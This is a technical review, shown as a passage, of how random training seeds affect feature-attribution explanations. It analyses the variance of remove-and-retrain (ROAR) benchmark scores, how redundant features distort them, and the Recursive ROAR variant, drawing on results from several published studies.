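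Next they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. All the models could still solve the task perfectly, but for texts in this class the correlation with the mean fell to around 0.7. Layer-wise relevance propagation can assign relevance only to words that are present, and no word in these texts is evidence for the answer. The remaining agreement seems to come partly from position, since the highest scores tended to go to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Attributions can therefore be fairly stable even when no word identifies the class.

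The choice of task had the largest effect. Loncour and colleagues compared the news-and-opinion task with one that separates astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts. They suggest that attributions were more stable for the abstracts because the two fields use such different vocabularies. That is plausible, since accuracy was also higher, at 99.8% against about 96%. But the tasks also differ in language, text length (148 tokens on average against 339) and pretrained model, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

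### Small networks and several measures at once

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) changed only the initial weights, keeping even the order of the training data fixed. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets, with 16 to 34 features, and 20 recurrent networks on short news texts. They then selected every model within 5% of the best accuracy. Nearly all qualified, except on a dataset of radar signals, where 51 of the 100 did. The output probabilities of the selected models were almost indistinguishable.

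Müller and colleagues compared attributions for the same input when the model or the attribution method changed, and also when neither changed. Their five methods were the gradient, ordinary SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the explained model's outputs on altered copies of the input.

When only the model changed, top-k overlap usually showed large disagreement between seeds, but Euclidean distances were small and varied little for the gradient-based methods on the simpler tabular datasets. Across all datasets and methods, the two kinds of measure rarely gave similar values, and neither was always stricter.

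The small distances may be partly due to how Müller and colleagues computed the gradients. They took the gradient of the predicted probability, which hardly changes when a model is very confident. All the scores are then close to zero, and therefore to one another, even if the features are ranked in a completely different order. ROAR depends on that order, so distances that are small for this reason are weak evidence that its results would be similar across seeds.

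Müller and colleagues also asked whether two methods that disagree on one model disagree on its retrained copies. Five methods make ten pairs, and for each model they ranked these pairs from most to least similar. The average Kendall correlation between rankings from different models was 0.57 to 0.73 when they judged similarity with the overlap measures and 0.69 to 0.95 when they used the distances. These averages are probably too high, because they left out correlations that were not statistically significant. With only ten pairs to rank, a correlation needs to be about 0.5 or more to be significant.

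### Randomness in the explainer

Some attribution methods use random numbers, so two runs on the same model can differ. Müller and colleagues found that this can be a serious problem when a method takes too few samples. On the news texts, repeated runs of KernelSHAP were on average about 65,000 apart in Euclidean distance with 25 samples, the default in the software they used, and 0.95 apart with 300 samples. The number of samples needed also varied between models that differed only in their initial weights. Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation use no random numbers, so the variation that Bogaert and colleagues measured must come from the models.

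Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, separately measured the variation due to the model's training seed and the variation due to the explainer's seed. The task was to predict from activity logs whether students would succeed in an online course. For each course, Swamy trained five BiLSTMs (recurrent networks that read a sequence in both directions) with different seeds. Their balanced accuracy was about equal, averaging between 0.93 and 0.98 depending on the course. She explained the predictions for 100 students per course with a counterfactual method, which looks for changes to the input that would alter the prediction. She then ran the explainer five times with different seeds on the best of the five models.

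Importance scores varied far more between the five models than between the five runs of the explainer. In two courses, the explainer's seed made almost no difference. In a signal-processing course, the total time a student spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 in one model and 0.00 in another.

This result does not hold for every explainer. When Swamy repeated the comparison with LIME and SHAP, both the model's seed and the explainer's seed caused a lot of variation. Running LIME once on each of several models can't separate the two effects. Swamy also tried adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs slightly altered to fool it. This made the counterfactual explanations more consistent in some courses, but did not reliably do the same for LIME or SHAP.

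### Cases where explanations were stable

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, report stable results across seeds. Their procedure, OSCAR, tests whether a classifier relies on a cue such as gender when its task is to recognise something else, such as hair colour. It works as follows:

1. Train three models: the classifier under test, a baseline classifier trained on balanced data, and a model that predicts gender.
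2. Compute an attribution map for every test image and every model, using Grad-CAM by default.
3. Divide each map into regions, average the scores within each region and rank the regions.
4. Take each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one profile per model.
5. Correlate the profiles of the tested classifier and the gender model, after removing what the baseline's profile can account for.

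Achara and colleagues repeated this with different training seeds on photographs of faces. For both architectures, the correlations from step 5 varied little across seeds, as did the simple correlations between profiles. They did not test whether the map for a single photograph stayed the same, and they note that attribution maps can vary with the seed. Still, the correlations in step 5 were high, at 0.96 for ResNet50 and 0.85 for InceptionV3, which would be unlikely if the profiles of separately trained models were mostly noise.

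The other case comes from immunology. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability From Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction*, study models that predict whether a T-cell receptor will bind to a protein fragment. They compute attributions at many points during training and group the parts of the input whose importance rises and falls in a similar way. For two of their models, they repeated this with three seeds and found similar groups each time.

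This is limited evidence, because Li and colleagues used only three seeds and compared plots of the groups without calculating an agreement score. For a different model in the same paper, they measured how often the parts with the highest attributions were also the parts closest to the binding partner in the real molecule. This hit rate fluctuated throughout training, even within a single run. When they also trained the model on experimentally measured structures, the hit rate stabilized within about 70 epochs, or passes through the training data.

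### Why some results are stable

Redundant features are probably a large part of the explanation. In the two-weight example, the attributions differed because either feature was enough to predict the target. News and opinion articles differ in many ways, including punctuation, vocabulary and sentence structure, so a classifier can use many combinations of cues. In the task with "John" and "James", only the name matters, and the attributions were almost identical. Even there, a model could detect only one of the names and predict the other class when it is absent, but the stable attributions in both classes suggest that models trained with different seeds did not rely on very different cues.

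The training data in the face experiment also made models trained with different seeds likely to rely on the same cue. Of the 10,000 photographs used to train the tested classifier, 9,950 showed either blond women or men who were not blond, so gender was an extremely good cue for hair colour. The ink marks around skin lesions are a similar case. A stable attribution therefore does not show that the model relies on the right features.

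Taking the median over 1,000 images may also hide some of the variation, because it removes differences that change from one image to the next. It can't remove differences that recur in every image. Runs A and B from the two-weight example would each still give all the credit to a different feature after averaging over a million inputs. Recurring differences seem to be common in practice, because Watson and colleagues' logistic regression could not have recognised the models without them.

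Merging features can remove even recurring differences. If both features of the two-weight example belong to the same region, the region gets the same total in runs A and B. Neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information, so runs can differ in which of them they use, and merging the pixels into one region removes that difference. Merging neighbours probably helps less with text, because words that carry the same information can be far apart.

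Grad-CAM merges pixels before OSCAR groups them into regions. At the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50, a 224 by 224 pixel photograph is reduced to a 7 by 7 grid, so each score covers a 32 by 32 pixel square. This may be why the choice of regions hardly affected the correlation for ResNet50, which was 0.96 or 0.97 with all four partitions of the face images that Achara and colleagues tried. ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues ran it, ranks individual pixels within individual images, so it benefits from neither kind of averaging.

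The evidence on whether pretraining makes attributions more consistent across seeds is mixed. Achara and colleagues started from pretrained weights. Watson and colleagues did the same for the X-ray DenseNet, and its attributions were more consistent than those of any single network they trained on digits, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. The CamemBERT models also shared their pretrained weights, yet their attributions had a correlation of only 0.15 on one text.

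Bogaert and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with a version that froze the pretrained layers and trained only the classification head. For a 51-word text, they took the seven highest-scoring words from each of 100 models. Only 10 different words appeared in these lists when the layers were frozen, whereas most of the words in the text appeared in at least one list with ordinary fine-tuning. So shared pretrained weights make attributions more stable, provided that the weights stay fixed during training.

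### Older and newer models

Most of these results come from small or old networks. Watson and colleagues' digit classifiers and Müller and colleagues' tabular networks are tiny by current standards, and some of the tabular networks have only eight hidden units. The 2026 experiments cover new tasks, but Loncour and colleagues used RoBERTa and CamemBERT, which date from 2019 and 2020, and Li and colleagues studied specialised models for a single biological problem.

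Computing time limits how many seeds a study can train. Bogaert and colleagues report that one pass through their training data took four minutes on a single graphics card, so fine-tuning 200 models for two passes each took about 27 hours. Nobody could repeat the full training run of a leading language model that many times. Fine-tuning many copies of one large pretrained model takes less computation, and the CamemBERT results suggest that it is worth trying, because the attributions there changed with the seed even though every model started from the same pretrained weights.

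## Where random seeds enter a remove-and-retrain score

Explained-model variance is the variation in a ROAR score from the seed of the explained model, which affects the deletions. Retraining variance is the variation from the seed of the evaluator model, which affects only how well that network learns despite the deletions. Hooker and colleagues measured only retraining variance, although both affect a comparison of two attribution methods.

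### One method, two equally good models, two scores

A small example shows how much the two kinds of variance can differ. Each data point has three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a label $y$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. Feature $a$ always equals the label. Feature $b$ is a coin flip, and $c=by$, so the product $bc$ also equals the label. Suppose one seed produces the model $f=a$ and another produces $f=bc$. Both models classify every data point correctly.

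Any reasonable attribution method gives all the credit to $a$ in the model $f=a$, and splits it between $b$ and $c$ in the model $f=bc$. Now delete the two highest-scoring features and retrain:

- For $f=a$, the deletion takes $a$ and, after a tie, $b$. The remaining feature $c$ is a coin flip that carries no information about the label, so the evaluator model can only guess and reaches 50%.
- For $f=bc$, the deletion takes $b$ and $c$. The evaluator model still has $a$ and reaches 100%.

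So the same method gets the best possible score with one seed and the worst possible score with the other, even though both attributions are right. Training five evaluator models instead of one would not reveal the problem, because all five would learn from the same altered data and reach about the same accuracy.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give a more general reason to treat the two seeds separately. They write $f$ for the explained classifier and $f'$ for the newly trained one, and argue that the accuracy $f'$ can reach depends on the mutual information between the altered images and their labels. Mutual information measures how much an image reduces the uncertainty about its label. It depends on which pixels the attribution of $f$ removed, not on $f'$. The explained model's seed can therefore change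 the maximum achievable accuracy, while the evaluator's seed affects only how far the score falls below it.

In symbols, let $A$ be the benchmark score, $s$ the seed of the explained model and $r$ the seed of the evaluator model. The total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_s\big(\mathbb E_r[A\mid s]\big)}_{\text{explained-model variance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_s\big[\operatorname{Var}_r(A\mid s)\big]}_{\text{retraining variance}} .$$

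An experiment with a single explained model has a single value of $s$. It can estimate how much the score varies with $r$ for that model, but it cannot estimate the explained-model variance.

Explained-model variance in practice is surely much smaller than in the three-feature example. A ROAR score averages over thousands of test images, so two explained models could delete quite different pixels from each image and still leave about the same amount of information in the dataset as a whole. Low agreement between attributions from different seeds therefore doesn't prove that the score is unstable. The score could also be unstable despite high agreement, because at a removal fraction of 90%, any two rankings delete mostly the same pixels but may keep entirely different ones, and the evaluator model gets most of its information from the pixels that are kept.

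An inference-time removal test has no evaluator model, so it has no retraining variance. The same seed determines both the deletions and the network that classifies the damaged images.

### What Hooker and colleagues repeated

Hooker and colleagues computed all the attributions for each dataset from one checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained network's weights. They then made 180 altered copies of each dataset by combining 18 rankings, five removal fractions and two versions of the test, one that deletes the top-ranked pixels and one that keeps only those. They trained five evaluator models from random initial weights on every copy. Across the three datasets, 2,700 evaluator models therefore depend on only three explained models.

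They probably could have explained other networks. They report accuracy on each intact dataset as an average of ten independent runs, so they had trained ten networks on the original images. Explaining more of them would have meant computing every attribution again and building new altered datasets for each one.

They report an accuracy of 63.53 ± 0.13 over five runs for random deletion of 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, but don't define the ±. They describe the variance between runs as very low everywhere and give the largest value for each dataset. For comparison, the last column below shows the gap between the best and worst of the three basic methods (gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) when the benchmark removes 90% of the pixels.

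| Dataset | Largest reported variance | Where it occurred | Gap between basic methods (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.32% | SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients, 70% removed | 3.62 |
| Birdsnap | 0.12% | VarGrad on gradients, 90% removed | 4.22 |
| Food 101 | 1.52% | SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients, 70% removed | 5.17 |

The unit of these variances is unclear. If accuracy is in percentage points, its variance is in squared points, and a value of 1.32 means a standard deviation of 1.15 points. Hooker and colleagues may instead have meant that the standard deviation was 1.32 points. They may also have computed the variance from accuracies between 0 and 1, but then 1.32% would mean a standard deviation of 11.5 points, which is too large to call very low. For ImageNet and Food 101, it makes little difference which of the first two readings is correct.

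The less favourable of those two is the standard deviation of 1.32 points on ImageNet. It gives the average of five evaluator models a standard error of 0.59 points, and the difference between two such averages a standard error of 0.83. The gap of 3.62 points is more than four times that. For Food 101, the standard error of the difference is 0.96, against a gap of 5.17. Chance variation in retraining is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the best and the worst basic method. Another five evaluator models, trained on the same altered images, would very probably rank the two methods in the same order.

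The evaluator models would all be trained on images with the same deletions, though. If the ImageNet checkpoint happened to suit the gradient method, every evaluator model trained on those images would reproduce the advantage. Increasing the number of evaluator models from five to five thousand would make the score very precise for that checkpoint, but would not show how the score varies between checkpoints.

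### Retraining noise and the size of the test set

Retraining noise has two components: some evaluator models may be better than others and would classify more new images correctly, while others may just be lucky with the particular images in the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured the two separately by training a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with the same settings and different seeds.

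After 64 epochs, accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. When Jordan split the test set in half, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so a high score was almost entirely luck.

The runs behaved almost as if each one tossed a separate biased coin for each test image. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and the measured share was 21.83%. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$, and let $n$ be the number of test images. Independent errors give a test-set variance of

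$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the CIFAR-10 networks; the measured value was 0.149. Jordan proves that the small excess in measured variance, multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy. That estimate corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. A thousand ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 0.118 points on the test set and an estimated 0.034 in true accuracy.

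An even simpler formula applies to two-class problems if the runs are calibrated as a group. This means, for example, that among the examples that 30% of the runs assign to a class, about 30% belong to it. If the runs also hardly differ in true accuracy, the variance of their test-set accuracy is roughly the error rate divided by $2n$. With an error rate of 10% and 2,000 test examples, the score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points even if all the evaluator models are equally good. Averaging over more evaluator models or using a larger test set reduces this noise, and the larger test set requires no further training.

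#### Applying this to ROAR

The ±0.13 for random deletion is close to the 0.118 that Jordan measured on ImageNet. If the ±0.13 is a standard deviation, the evaluator models in that condition were probably about equally good, and most of the variation came from chance differences in which of the 50,000 test images each model classified correctly.

The largest ImageNet variance, which occurred where average accuracy was 29.45%, needs a different explanation. For a given average accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, independent errors produce the most variance when all images are equally difficult, and that maximum is $p(1-p)/n$. With 50,000 images, the maximum standard deviation is 0.20 points. The reported variance implies a standard deviation of at least 1.15 points, which makes the variance about 32 times the maximum. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a variance, and the largest of 180 such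 estimates will be too high, but typically by a factor of about four. So these evaluator models probably differed in quality. The same holds for the largest variance on Food 101, which is about 16 times the maximum for independent errors.

A likely reason is that Hooker and colleagues chose the training settings once for each dataset and used them for every altered copy. Settings that suit intact photographs may not suit photographs with 70% of their pixels missing. Jordan found that runs differ in true accuracy when training is too short or the learning rate is too high. After four epochs of training instead of 64, its standard deviation was 0.52 points. Doubling the best learning rate raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but multiplied the estimated variance in true accuracy by five. Nobody seems to have checked whether either problem affected ROAR.

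By contrast, the reported maximum of 0.12 for Birdsnap is lower than it should be, whether it is a variance or a standard deviation. Birdsnap has only 2,443 test images, so its scores should be the noisiest. If its images were individually as unpredictable as those in Jordan's ImageNet experiment, the standard deviation would be about 0.53 points and the variance about 0.29. The reported figure deserves little weight until somebody repeats the measurement.

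#### Less stable training

Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that all seeds are about equally good, one of which is data unlike the training data. Across seeds, the same ImageNet networks had a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.257 percentage points on sketches of objects, compared with 0.034 on ordinary photographs. ROAR largely avoids this problem by retraining on the modified images, but a test that removes features only at inference time does not.

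The other exception is unstable fine-tuning, which matters for benchmarks on text. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, found similar instability in a version of ROAR for text. They trained RoBERTa with five seeds on each of eight tasks. Before they masked any words, performance on film reviews was 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 points on either side. On a synthetic question-answering task it was 81%, with an interval from 61% to about 88%. That task has 1,000 test questions, so if errors were independent, the standard deviation between runs would be at most 1.2 points. Most of the interval must therefore reflect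 real differences between the trained models. Whether five evaluator models are enough thus depends on the task.

#### Fixing only part of the seed

Fixing the initial weights and letting only the data order vary would probably not reduce retraining noise. In 4,000 full-length runs, Jordan varied only the initial weights and got a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when the initial weights, the data order and the random changes to the images all varied. Multiplying one initial weight by 1.001 made two networks disagree on 5.14% of the test images after 128 epochs, compared with 5.19% for entirely different seeds.

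Training the evaluator models of two attribution methods with the same seed is therefore unlikely to cancel the random variation in their scores when the methods are compared. The methods delete different pixels, so the two training runs differ from the first step by much more than one slightly altered weight.

### The variance of a comparison

People mostly use ROAR to compare methods, so the variance of a difference matters more than the variance of a single score. Let $Y_{msr}$ be the score of method $m$ when it explains model $s$ and the evaluator is run $r$. A simple model of the score is

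$$Y_{msr}=\mu_m+u_s+v_{ms}+e_{msr}.$$

The term $\mu_m$ is the method's average over all seeds. The effect $u_s$ comes from the explained model and is shared by all methods. For example, one model may rely on an unusually compact part of each object, so that every method that tracks it removes more information. The interaction $v_{ms}$ is the extra advantage or disadvantage that model $s$ gives method $m$ in particular. The last term, $e_{msr}$, is retraining noise, including luck with the test set. We assume that the three random terms are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_u$, $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$.

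Suppose that both methods explain the same $S$ models, and that the benchmark trains $R$ evaluator models for each method on each of them. The shared effect $u_s$ then cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. What remains for each method is the average of $S$ interactions, with variance $\sigma_v^2/S$, and the average of $SR$ retraining errors, with variance $\sigma_e^2/(SR)$. The difference $D$ between the two methods therefore has variance

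$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=2\left(\frac{\sigma_v^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{SR}\right).$$

More evaluator models for each explained model reduce only the second term. More explained models reduce both.

Here is an example with invented values, $\sigma_v=1.5$ and $\sigma_e=1$ percentage points:

| Explained models ($S$) | Evaluator models for each ($R$) | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
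| 1 | 1 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.21 |
| 1 | unlimited | 2.12 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.14 |

The second and fourth rows both require five retrainings per method, but the row with five explained models has about half the standard error. With one explained model, the standard error cannot fall below 2.12, however many retrainings are run.

A researcher with one explained model would also underestimate the error. The interaction is the same in all five runs, so it adds nothing to the scatter between them. The standard error calculated from that scatter would be $\sqrt{2/5}=0.63$ instead of 2.21. A gap of 2 points between two methods would look like more than three standard errors, when it is less than one.

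The advantage of using more explained models depends entirely on $\sigma_v$. If $\sigma_v$ were zero, both designs with five retrainings would have a standard error of 0.63. The formula also assumes independence, but gradient-based methods probably benefit from some of the same explained models. If so, the interactions partly cancel, and the formula overstates the variance of a comparison between these methods.

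Using five explained models also takes more compute than the number of retrainings suggests. Training the five models adds little, since Hooker and colleagues trained 900 evaluator models per dataset anyway, but computing the attributions can add a lot. SmoothGrad-Squared on integrated gradients, as they ran it, takes 25 gradients for each of 15 noisy copies of an image, or 375 gradients per image, and each new explained model requires computing them all again.

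#### How large the interaction would have to be

With one explained model and negligible retraining noise, the formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt2\,\sigma_v$ for a difference between methods. The original benchmark's ImageNet gap of 3.62 points equals two standard errors if $\sigma_v$ is 1.3 points. The corresponding thresholds for Birdsnap and Food 101 are 1.5 and 1.8 points. The true thresholds are a little lower because the gaps are between the best and worst of three methods, which would differ somewhat by chance alone. Hooker and colleagues' data are not enough to determine whether $\sigma_v$ is above or below these values.

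In comparisons with the random ranking, $u_s$ no longer cancels, because random deletion ignores the explained model and $u_s$ affects only the attribution method. Even so, the explained model's seed can't plausibly account for the largest margin over random deletion, which was 60 points for SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients on Food 101. The seed would have to move the method's score by a standard deviation of about 30 points to bring that margin within two standard errors.

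#### Five removal fractions are not five replications

Hooker and colleagues stress that their results were consistent across removal fractions and datasets. The five fractions for one dataset all use the same attributions, and each larger deletion contains the smaller ones, so a checkpoint that favours one method could shift that method's whole curve. Agreement across the three datasets is better evidence, because the attributions for each dataset explain a different model. The basic methods do worse than random deletion at 90% removal on all three.

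The order of the basic methods varies across datasets. At 90% removal, the gradient method did best on ImageNet and Birdsnap, while guided backpropagation did best on Food 101 and worst on ImageNet. VarGrad worked better with gradients than with guided backpropagation on ImageNet (10.41% against 14.93%) but worse on Birdsnap (9.23% against 5.20%). Hooker and colleagues suggest that the best choice may vary by task. That could well be right, but each dataset had only one checkpoint, so the explained model changed along with the task and the design cannot separate their effects.

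### Which seeds other benchmarks varied

When later users of remove-and-retrain tests repeated any part of the procedure, they usually repeated the retraining. As recently as 2026, Sarpong and Commey described ROAR as training "a fresh model" on the masked data for each evaluation point, but did not mention training new versions of the model being explained.

In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) used ROAR to test PruneGrad, a method that removes the less important neurons for a given image before computing the gradient. They compared eight methods at five removal fractions and retrained three times for each combination, for a total of 120 evaluator models per dataset. They left out ImageNet because it would have required too many retrainings. They do not mention training the explained model more than once.

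*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) trains one classifier on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, computes attributions from it, then trains one model from scratch on the altered images and reports that model's accuracy. With only one run, even the variance from retraining can't be estimated.

Madsen and colleagues probably varied the seeds of both the explained model and the evaluators. Their method, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the attributions on the newly trained model after each round of masking, so every evaluator except the last is also the model explained in the next round. They average all results over five seeds, including a separate measurement of how concentrated the attributions are. That measurement needs no retraining on masked text, so averaging it over five seeds suggests that they explained five different models. They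 also state that their benchmark evaluates an architecture and not a specific trained model. If this reading is correct, their confidence intervals include the variance from both seeds but don't separate the two contributions.

Song and colleagues, who showed that blurring attributions improves ROAR scores, report averages of five trials but don't define a trial. Their pseudocode begins by training the explained model, so a trial that ran all of it would vary both seeds. They also measured the smoothness of the attributions "in each ROAR trial", which would make most sense if the attributions changed between trials. But a trial could equally mean training a new evaluator model on the same altered images.

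| Benchmark | Data | Repetitions | Was the explained model retrained too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (Hooker and colleagues) | ImageNet, Birdsnap, Food 101 | 5 evaluator models | No, one checkpoint per dataset |
| PruneGrad test (Khakzar and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, Birdsnap | 3 evaluator models | Not stated |
| *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* | CIFAR-10 | None described | No, one classifier |
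| Recursive ROAR (Madsen and colleagues) | Eight text tasks | 5 seeds | Probably |
| Blurring test (Song and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), CUB-200 | 5 trials | Not stated |

The repetitions in this table differ in how much of training the seed affects, even where the numbers match. Hooker and colleagues trained every evaluator model from random initial weights. Song and colleagues started their CUB-200 models from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and Madsen and colleagues similarly started from a pretrained RoBERTa, so their seeds affected only the later part of training.

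## How redundant features make a faithful explanation score badly

When features are redundant, an exact attribution can score worse than a random ranking, and training with more seeds does not fix this. Sarpong and Commey write that a faithful attribution should lower retrained accuracy much more than random deletion does, which is reasonable when every feature carries information that no other feature has.

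### Two exact attributions with different scores

Suppose each data point has three features. Features $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $x_3$ is an unrelated coin flip. One seed produces the single-feature model $f=x_1$, and another produces the split model $f=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$. As in the two-weight example, both models predict the label perfectly. With a baseline of zero, input times gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the same attributions for the score of the correct class, which are $(1,0,0)$ for the single-feature model and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ for the split model.

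Next, ROAR deletes the two highest-scoring features and retrains. For the split model, this removes both copies of the label, so the evaluator model can only guess and its accuracy is 50%, the best possible ROAR score. For the single-feature model, ROAR deletes $x_1$ first, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ tie for second with scores of zero. If it deletes $x_2$, accuracy is again 50%. If it deletes $x_3$, the evaluator model learns to use $x_2$ and reaches 100%. With random tie-breaking, the average is 75%.

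Deleting two features at random leaves a copy of the label two times out of three, so the average accuracy is 83%. The exact attribution of the single-feature model therefore scores only slightly better than random. If the sorting routine always happens to delete $x_3$ before $x_2$, the attribution scores worse than random.

A less faithful method can get a better ROAR score. For example, a method that ignores the model and scores each feature by its correlation with the label returns $(1,1,0)$ for both models, so it gives $x_2$ a high score even when the model doesn't use it. Its ROAR score is 50% for every seed.

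The problem remains when thousands of coin flips replace $x_3$ and the code breaks ties separately for each data point. Deleting a fraction $t$ of the features in the order given by the single-feature model's exact attribution always removes $x_1$, and removes $x_2$ with probability of about $t$. An ideal evaluator model then reaches $100-50t$ percent accuracy. Random deletion removes both copies with probability of about $t^2$, so the accuracy is $100-50t^2$ percent. The gap is widest at $t=0.5$, where the accuracies are 75% and 87.5%. For the split model, accuracy falls to 50% once two features are deleted.

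A trained network's output usually depends at least slightly on each feature, so exact ties are rare. But a redundant feature with a tiny weight will also rank low, so its information will remain in the data through most of the deletions.

### Hooker and colleagues on redundancy

Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every member of a redundant set is gone, and they measure accuracy at several removal fractions partly for this reason. They expect a sharp drop at the fraction where the last member is removed.

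That works if the last copy disappears from every image at about the same fraction. In the example with thousands of coin flips, $x_2$ disappears from a few more data points at each step, so accuracy declines in a straight line with no sharp drop. ROAR ranks the pixels of each image separately, so a gradual decline seems more likely in practice.

Hooker and colleagues also exclude some models from the test. A decision stump, for example, predicts from a single feature. If another feature carries the same information, a random ranking can appear better than the best possible one. In such cases, they suggest recomputing the attributions after each retraining. For algorithms that explicitly select features, they suggest masking the ignored features before retraining. Masking would work for the single-feature model because, with $x_2$ and $x_3$ already masked, deleting $x_1$ leaves no features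 to train on, and accuracy falls to 50%.

Hooker and colleagues consider ROAR valid without these remedies for linear models and deep networks, because such models allow all features to contribute to a prediction. But a model that can use every feature may still rely on only some of them. The single-feature model, for example, is linear but gives $x_2$ a weight of zero. Hooker and colleagues also say their experiments show that deep networks don't need recomputation, but they had no direct comparison because, by their own account, the experiments were too large for recomputation.

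Redundancy is probably common in images. Hooker and colleagues suggest that it explains why retrained networks remained so accurate after random deletion. Because either redundancy or a wrong attribution can cause a poor ROAR score, Madsen and colleagues conclude that ROAR can show that a method is faithful to some degree, but never that it is unfaithful.

### Recursive ROAR

Madsen and colleagues designed Recursive ROAR to remove this ambiguity. They recompute the attributions after every deletion, as follows:

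1. Train a model on the original texts and compute an attribution for each text.
2. Replace the top 10% of tokens in each text with a special mask token.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance on the masked test set.
4. Compute attributions for this new model and mask another 10% of the tokens, keeping the earlier masks in place.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every token is masked.

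Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the first model relies on "great". Ordinary ROAR masks that word and then continues down the same ranking. "Liked" may be near the bottom of that ranking because the model could classify the review without it. Recursive ROAR masks "great" and trains a new model, which now has to rely on "liked", so a faithful attribution puts that word at the top of the next ranking.

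The same procedure resolves the three-feature example if it deletes one feature at a time. After it deletes $x_1$, the new model must use $x_2$, so the attribution is $(0,1,0)$ and the next deletion removes $x_2$. The exact method then gets 50% for both explained models.

Madsen and colleagues tested the idea on the 16-feature artificial data from the original ROAR paper, using the weights of a linear model as the attribution. The accuracy curve matched the one for deleting the four informative features first, while ordinary ROAR's was worse. Like the original test on these data, this test gives better evidence about which features predict the label than about whether the attribution is faithful to the fitted model.

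#### The summary score

To compare methods with a single number, Madsen and colleagues use the relative area between curves, or RACU. Let $r_i$ be the fraction of tokens masked at step $i$, $p_i$ the performance when the attribution chooses the tokens, and $b_i$ the performance when the choice is random. With $I$ as the last step, where every token is masked,

$$\mathrm{RACU}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}\tfrac12(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}\tfrac12(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]} .$$

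The score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, divided by the area the method would gain if performance fell immediately to its level with everything masked. A score of zero means the method is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse.

In the three-feature example with ordinary ROAR, the exact method has a RACU of 8% for the single-feature model and 31% for the split model. With Recursive ROAR, its RACU is 31% for both models. No ranking can score higher than 31% here, because deleting one feature always leaves a copy of the label. The highest achievable RACU therefore depends on how redundant the data are, which makes it risky to compare scores across tasks.

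#### Results on eight datasets

Madsen and colleagues tested two architectures, RoBERTa and a BiLSTM with attention. The attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the BiLSTM's summary of the text, and people often use them as an attribution. The table gives RACU in percent for three of the four attribution methods they tested, leaving out input times gradient.

| Dataset | Attention (BiLSTM) | Gradient (BiLSTM) | Integrated gradients (BiLSTM) | Gradient (RoBERTa) | Integrated gradients (RoBERTa) |
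|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia (hospital records) | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SST (film reviews) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-1 (synthetic questions) | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
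| bAbI-2 (synthetic questions) | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 (synthetic questions) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

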